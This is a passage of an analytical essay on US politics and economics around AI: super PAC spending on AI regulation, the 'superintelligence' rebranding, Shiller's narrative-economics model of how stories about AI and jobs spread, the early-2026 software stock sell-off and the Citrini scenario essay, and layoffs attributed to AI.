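For now, the evidence favours the third view, that people react to who gains and who decides. Residents objected to particular terms, such as secrecy and tax breaks, and they had a vote. But a local ban may do little for people worried about AI, because the developer can build in another state and office workers in Ohio will face the same software.

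### Money for and against regulation

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and uniform national rules that override state laws, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

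Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Super PACs have to report their donors, unlike NELA, which kept its name off much of the material it paid for in the 1920s.

The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say it had helped beat a co-writer of a law it disliked, but the district will still send a supporter of similar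 rules to Congress.

The networks then spent much less in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who thinks the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but they may instead have been backing likely winners to gain goodwill in Washington, which doesn't require changing voters' minds. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs put money into safe seats to reward loyal members of Congress and improve their own win rate. The industry's main network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake.

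The AI groups mostly failed when they tried to win close races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Democrats did well across the country that night, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even if AI had not been an issue.

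The widely quoted figure of $250 million should be read with care for the same reason. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by 4 November. But about two-thirds of that money came from the crypto industry. The AI groups' total was $79 million, spread over 68 House and Senate seats.

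Both sides also paid for campaigns about AI itself. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action would try to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans, who are less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious. Around the end of August, Build American AI, a group reportedly funded by Leading the Future, began advertising the benefits of data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The group said only that the campaign cost "millions of dollars", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*.

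Nobody has published a measurement of how either campaign affected opinion. The Annenberg survey that found 61% opposition came before the advertisements. Ohio's towns later approved nearly all the proposed restrictions, but we have no similar towns that saw no advertisements to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the industry would have done even worse if it hadn't advertised. Sam Altman, whose colleague had paid for much of this campaigning, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

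### Calling it superintelligence

The campaign to change the story about AI has extended to the technology's name. At a White House summit on 29 September 2026, President Trump declared "superintelligence", or SI, the executive branch's preferred term, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" the same day (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already begun to call data centres "superintelligence factories", and he corrected himself when he said "AI" by mistake at the summit.

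Lawler describes the new label as part of a wider effort by leaders to change how people talk about AI, because they fear that public hostility will slow the technology down. Some companies told him they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies but didn't expect it to spread further.

The new name hadn't spread by the end of that week. In a YouGov poll, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll came too early to show whether a new name can change opinion, and YouGov asked only which name people liked. Researchers could test for an effect by asking half of a sample how they feel about AI and the other half about SI.

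Calling AI "superintelligence" could also backfire by making people worry more about their jobs. People seem to worry more about work as they come to respect what AI can do, and the new name implies that machines will think better than people. It may worry an accountant who wasn't afraid of an "artificial" assistant.

The president and the executives had noticed that the public was unhappy, and they responded with a new word and the voluntary accord, which imposed few obligations. Trump said the companies would "self-police", with internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the seven-country experiment, Americans were among those who preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

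### Where federal optimism came from

Since January 2025 the federal government has mostly told an optimistic story about AI. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, and in July 2025 the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*.

Public opinion can't explain that. American concern about AI had barely changed since 2023, and most Americans wanted rules for it even if they slowed its development. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the major powers' policies, the American approach is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

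Rivalry with China can't explain the policy reversal on its own, though officials usually give it as the reason and may well believe it. Joe Biden's administration was also worried about China and restricted sales of advanced chips to it from 2022, yet it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

The president and the people with influence over him did change. Andreessen and Horowitz had both supported Trump's 2024 campaign. Leading the Future can't have caused the reversal, because it started after the action plan came out, but its donors already had influence. The industry also cites competition with China in its lobbying. Build American AI said that driving away investment would "undermine America's ability to lead". This makes it hard to separate the effects of lobbying and concern about China, since a legislator who votes for light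 regulation because of China may have got that argument from a company.

American lobbying can't be the whole explanation either, because governments are usually optimistic about AI. Parties in power were more optimistic than their opponents across the 33 parliaments, and competitiveness and innovation was the largest theme in speeches about AI's opportunities. The US Congress leaned further towards opportunity than most. Almost any American government would probably have promoted AI, and the industry's influence on this one probably explains why it did so with so few rules.

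Public opinion has had more influence when Congress has had to vote publicly. Many AI companies supported a proposal in a 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for several years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. State officials from both parties had lobbied hard against the proposal, so senators may have been responding to governors more than to polls. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which didn't require a vote, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

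## Whether stories about AI and jobs change the economy itself

Stories about AI taking jobs may affect the economy before they affect policy. Voters who worry about AI need a ballot measure or a willing legislature to change anything, but an investor who hears such a story can sell shares the same morning, an employer can freeze hiring, and a student can apply for a different course. If enough people do this, the story may cause some of the damage it describes. This risk of a self-fulfilling prediction is the main danger in warnings like Amodei's.

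### How a story spreads

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, argues that viral stories move whole economies, a theory he calls narrative economics. For example, a bookkeeper who hears that machines are taking over office work might put off buying a car. If the dealer then sells less and lays off a salesman, the salesman's friends have a reason to believe the story. Other economists had studied how stories shape individual decisions, but Shiller's claim about whole economies was new, according to *Narratives in economics* (2021), a survey of the field. He thinks people are more likely to remember and repeat a story that has a person in it.

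Shiller borrows his mathematics from epidemiology. His slides for a 2019 talk, published by LSE (2019), the London School of Economics, use a model of disease that Kermack and McKendrick devised in 1927. In it, S is the share of the population who haven't yet picked up the story, I is the share who are repeating it, and R is the share who used to repeat it and have stopped. Three equations describe how these shares change over time, t:

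- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

The expression dS/dt is the speed at which S changes, and the other two work the same way. The contagion rate, c, is the number of people each teller would win over in a week if nobody else knew the story. The forgetting rate, r, is the share of tellers who lose interest each week. New tellers therefore appear at the rate cSI, which is high only when many people are telling the story and many others haven't picked it up.

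Suppose people repeat a story for ten weeks on average, so r is 0.1, and at the start each teller wins over one person every five weeks, so c is 0.2. Each teller then passes the story to two others before losing interest, and the number of tellers doubles about every seven weeks. Growth slows as tellers meet more people who already know the story, and it stops once half the population has picked it up, because each teller then passes it to only one other person.

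| Stage | Haven't picked it up | Repeating it | Have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Peak | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| End | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the tellers were a quarter less persuasive, only 6% would be repeating the story at its peak and 58% would ever repeat it. If each teller recruited fewer than one other person, the story would die out. Small differences in appeal therefore greatly affect how far a story spreads, and nobody knows how to measure appeal in advance. Shiller admits that we don't know why particular stories go viral, according to a review of his 2019 book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He suspects that several related stories may have to circulate together.

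The model fits stories about AI imperfectly. It assumes that stories spread from one person to another, and Shiller thinks economic stories mostly rise from ordinary conversation. But the 2025 warnings about office jobs came from chief executives, who could reach millions of people with one interview. People who stop repeating a story may also keep believing it and saving money because of it.

Shiller argues that old stories come back in new forms. He treats the fear of labour-saving machines in the 1930s, the later automation scare and today's worry about AI as versions of one story, and he suspects that it deepened the Depression by making people afraid to spend. But employers kept hiring in the 1960s, even though many Americans had heard that automation would end work. A story can evidently spread widely without doing much harm when other forces are strengthening the economy.

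### Separating the story from the event

The main objection to Shiller is that people talk more about machines taking jobs when jobs are scarce, so the story and unemployment would rise together even if the story had no effect. *Can LLMs Learn Macroeconomic Narratives from Social Media?* (2024) calls proof of a causal link "challenging" and tests the easier question of whether stories taken from social media help to forecast the economy, which was also hard to show.

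Critics also object to Shiller's evidence, much of which is counts of how often a word or phrase appears in print. An article that mocks the idea of a jobs apocalypse adds as much to the count as one that predicts it. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) improves on this by using language models to look for statements that one event causes another. "AI use rose in March" wouldn't qualify, but "AI use rose, so firms hired fewer graduates" might. This method measures what people claim more accurately, but it still doesn't measure whether readers believed them.

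Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry used software to identify the stories that American firms were telling about themselves, then checked what the firms did next, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024). Firms that adopted an optimistic story expanded. Their optimism didn't predict their later results, which suggests it didn't come from private knowledge of good prospects. It also spread from firm to firm. Flynn and Sastry estimate that such stories explain 32% of the fall in output in the recession of the early 2000s and 18% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

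Those percentages depend on their model of the economy as well as the data, so they are less certain than the finding about individual firms. But the same reasoning applies to AI. Researchers would need to compare people or firms that heard a story about AI and acted on it with others that had the same real exposure to AI but didn't hear the story, and then show that later facts didn't justify the difference between them.

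### Software shares in early 2026

Share prices are the easiest place to look for an effect, because they change within minutes of the news. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks, and investors began to doubt that customers would keep paying for office software. The S&P index of North American software companies fell 15% that month, its worst month since October 2008, according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’*.

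After Anthropic released plugins for work such as sales and marketing on 30 January, the sell-off in software stocks got worse. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reports that shares in companies with large data businesses, such as Thomson Reuters, fell sharply on 3 February. By the next day, the software and services companies in the S&P 500 had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about $830 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

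The plugins were modest bundles of prompts, data and scripts that adapt Claude to a task, and they ran only in a research preview. Investors may have overreacted to a good story or learned something true about where software was heading. They were also moving money out of technology shares in general and into parts of the market that had lagged, according to Reuters' *'Software-mageddon' leaves investors bargain-hunting but wary* (2026).

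Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* repeats an argument by Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya that investors were inconsistent to mark down big cloud companies because spending on AI might not pay off, and software companies because AI would destroy them. Both can be true, though Dubach thinks otherwise. If several AI companies compete hard enough, their products could ruin software firms while earning their own investors very little.

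### The Citrini essay

A better test came on Sunday 22 February, when the small firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which spread under the name "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is a fictional memo from June 2028, in which unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

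In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The people who lose their jobs spend less, as do professionals who fear they will be next, so other companies sell less and cut their own staff to protect profits. Citrini describes this as "a feedback loop with no natural brake". The scenario also includes the kind of character Shiller would expect, a product manager who used to earn $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber.

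On Monday the Dow Jones index dropped about 800 points. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, and that American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all named in Citrini's essay, also fell sharply. DoorDash, the essay's "poster child" for businesses that depend on customers' habits, closed lower too. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

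The Citrini essay was only partly responsible for Monday's fall in share prices. Investors were also worried about trade policy that day. Software shares had been sliding since the plugins appeared, and SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) treats Monday's losses as the latest in that series. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the essay had come out the day before. The falls in the companies Citrini had named are stronger evidence of the essay's effect than the fall in the whole market, since uncertainty about tariffs gave investors no particular reason to sell a food-delivery app. The essay contained no new data about these firms, so any losses it caused came from the story alone.

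Economists usually measure such effects with an event study. They estimate the return a share would normally have on a given day as a + bM, where M is the market's return that day, b is how strongly the share responds to it, and a is the share's usual return when the market is flat. They then subtract this expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share with a = 0 and b = 1.2 falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its expected return is -1.2% and its abnormal return is -4.8%.

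*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to AI news in early 2026, using 31 companies. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, which the paper treats as the day the market confirmed its view of AI's threat to older computer systems. But the paper's main window runs from one trading day before each event to one day after, so it includes the Monday of the Citrini fall, and the method can't separate that fall from the reaction to the 24 February event.

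Overlapping events often make it hard to isolate the effect of a story. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) looks at two Chinese AI models whose releases hit share prices. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares didn't plunge until Monday the 27th. The model hadn't changed in between, but commentators had spread the news that it was unusually cheap to train. This looks like contagion, although investors were also seeing the first figures on how many people were using it. Investors reacted almost at once when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Both episodes fell during earnings season, and the second coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

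Investors respond to products as well as stories. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading AI models and finds that the shares that had tracked AI use most closely outperformed the others around the release dates.

A fall in share prices changes the wider economy only if it affects spending or employment. By a common rule of thumb, households eventually cut their annual spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a lasting loss of $830 billion would reduce spending by about $25 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of American output. The larger risk is that companies whose shares have collapsed will cut staff to win back investors, which is also how Citrini's spiral begins.

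### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is probably how AI has affected most young workers.

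Figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, vary sharply from month to month. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives the AI figure for November, and Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals for October and November.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
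| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large companies can dominate a month's total of job cuts blamed on AI, and companies' readiness to name AI may also rise and fall, so the drop in October and rebound in November don't show that AI's usefulness changed. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41%. This is weak evidence that companies have been relabelling ordinary layoffs, because more than half of the overall fall came from government, which had cut jobs on a huge scale the year before.

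Companies have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that investors had begun to mark down the shares of firms that announced layoffs. A chief executive who credits AI for the cuts seems to be modernising instead of admitting to weak sales. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler treat narratives as simplified causal models, which can mislead by omitting a cause that matters. "AI let us cut 1,000 jobs" could be true and still omit that sales were weak.

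Layoffs linked to AI don't always involve AI replacing workers. Salesforce, a software company, replaced thousands of customer-service workers with AI agents. Fortune (2025) also lists Meta's cut of 600 jobs in its own AI division among AI-linked layoffs, though a company that dismisses people who build AI hasn't necessarily replaced them with it. The public linked the layoffs at Amazon to AI before the company did. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned that AI would reduce the number of employees, but when large cuts came he said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Goldman's bankers said in late 2025 that only 11% of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI.

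Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI, which is different from replacing workers with it or using it as an excuse for layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at an outplacement firm, said that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. A company might dismiss a hundred people to pay for computing power, so that they lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. The same spending creates jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

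The layoffs most relevant to Shiller's theory are those that employers make because they expect AI to do the work later. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, a plan that must rest partly on a forecast. November's AI cuts came largely from consumer goods makers and insurers, while earlier ones came mostly from technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This shift could reflect managers copying a fashionable explanation for layoffs, or useful software spreading from one industry to the next.

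Goldman's analysis of job openings leaves unclear whether AI or belief in AI is reducing hiring. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports no clear link between AI and layoffs across the economy, but companies that discussed AI in relation to their workforce had cut job openings more sharply. Researchers could divide those companies by how much they spend on AI. If the ones that talk about AI but barely use it have also stopped hiring, and their productivity doesn't later improve, then belief in AI is reducing jobs ahead of the technology itself.

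Employers that cite AI for job cuts could make the question easier to answer by naming the work it changes, as Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast urge in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). A company that can say which tasks its software took over, and when, is unlikely to be using AI as an excuse.

### Workers, savers and students

Shiller's mechanism works through people who fear for themselves. Someone who expects a stranger to lose a job has little reason to save more, so polls about jobs in general are the wrong ones to use. In Quinnipiac's March survey, only 30% feared that AI would make their own job obsolete. Their fear affects the economy only if they spend less because of it. If those workers account for 30% of household spending and each cut theirs by 3%, total household spending would fall by 0.9%, enough to slow the economy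 noticeably.

Experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Golin and Rauh found little evidence that a message alone creates this kind of personal fear or changes career plans. But both teams recorded only what participants said and did not track their bank accounts or careers.

Students may be more susceptible to these stories than workers, because they have to guess what the job market will be like in several years and have no experience in the field to check a story against. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and about 38,000 in 2009, according to federal education statistics. The dot-com crash had destroyed many programming jobs, and people widely predicted that the rest would move to India. The crash was real, so students weren't reacting only to a story. But software companies were hiring again by the middle of the decade, while the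 number of new graduates kept falling.

A student who avoids accounting or programming today may likewise be responding to facts, given how young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared. A mistaken choice can cost that student a lot but the country little. In the earlier invented example, a warning that lawmakers heed half the time was worth $5 billion. To cancel that out, 100,000 students would each have to lose $50,000 by giving up a course they should have taken.

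Education authorities could test the effect by giving a careers lesson on forecasts of AI and jobs to randomly chosen schools, then comparing what pupils from those schools and others apply to study. Applications are real decisions, and authorities already record them. If the lesson led fewer pupils to apply for courses leading to jobs exposed to AI, the forecasts would be the cause, because both groups of schools would face the same job market.

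Trade unions have already acted on expectations about AI's effect on jobs. When Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, pay was the largest issue, but they also demanded limits on AI, within months of ChatGPT's release. The contract they won lets writers use AI with the company's consent and stops studios from requiring them to use it. Studios had not replaced writers with AI on any scale by then, so the writers' fears changed the terms of their work before the technology did.
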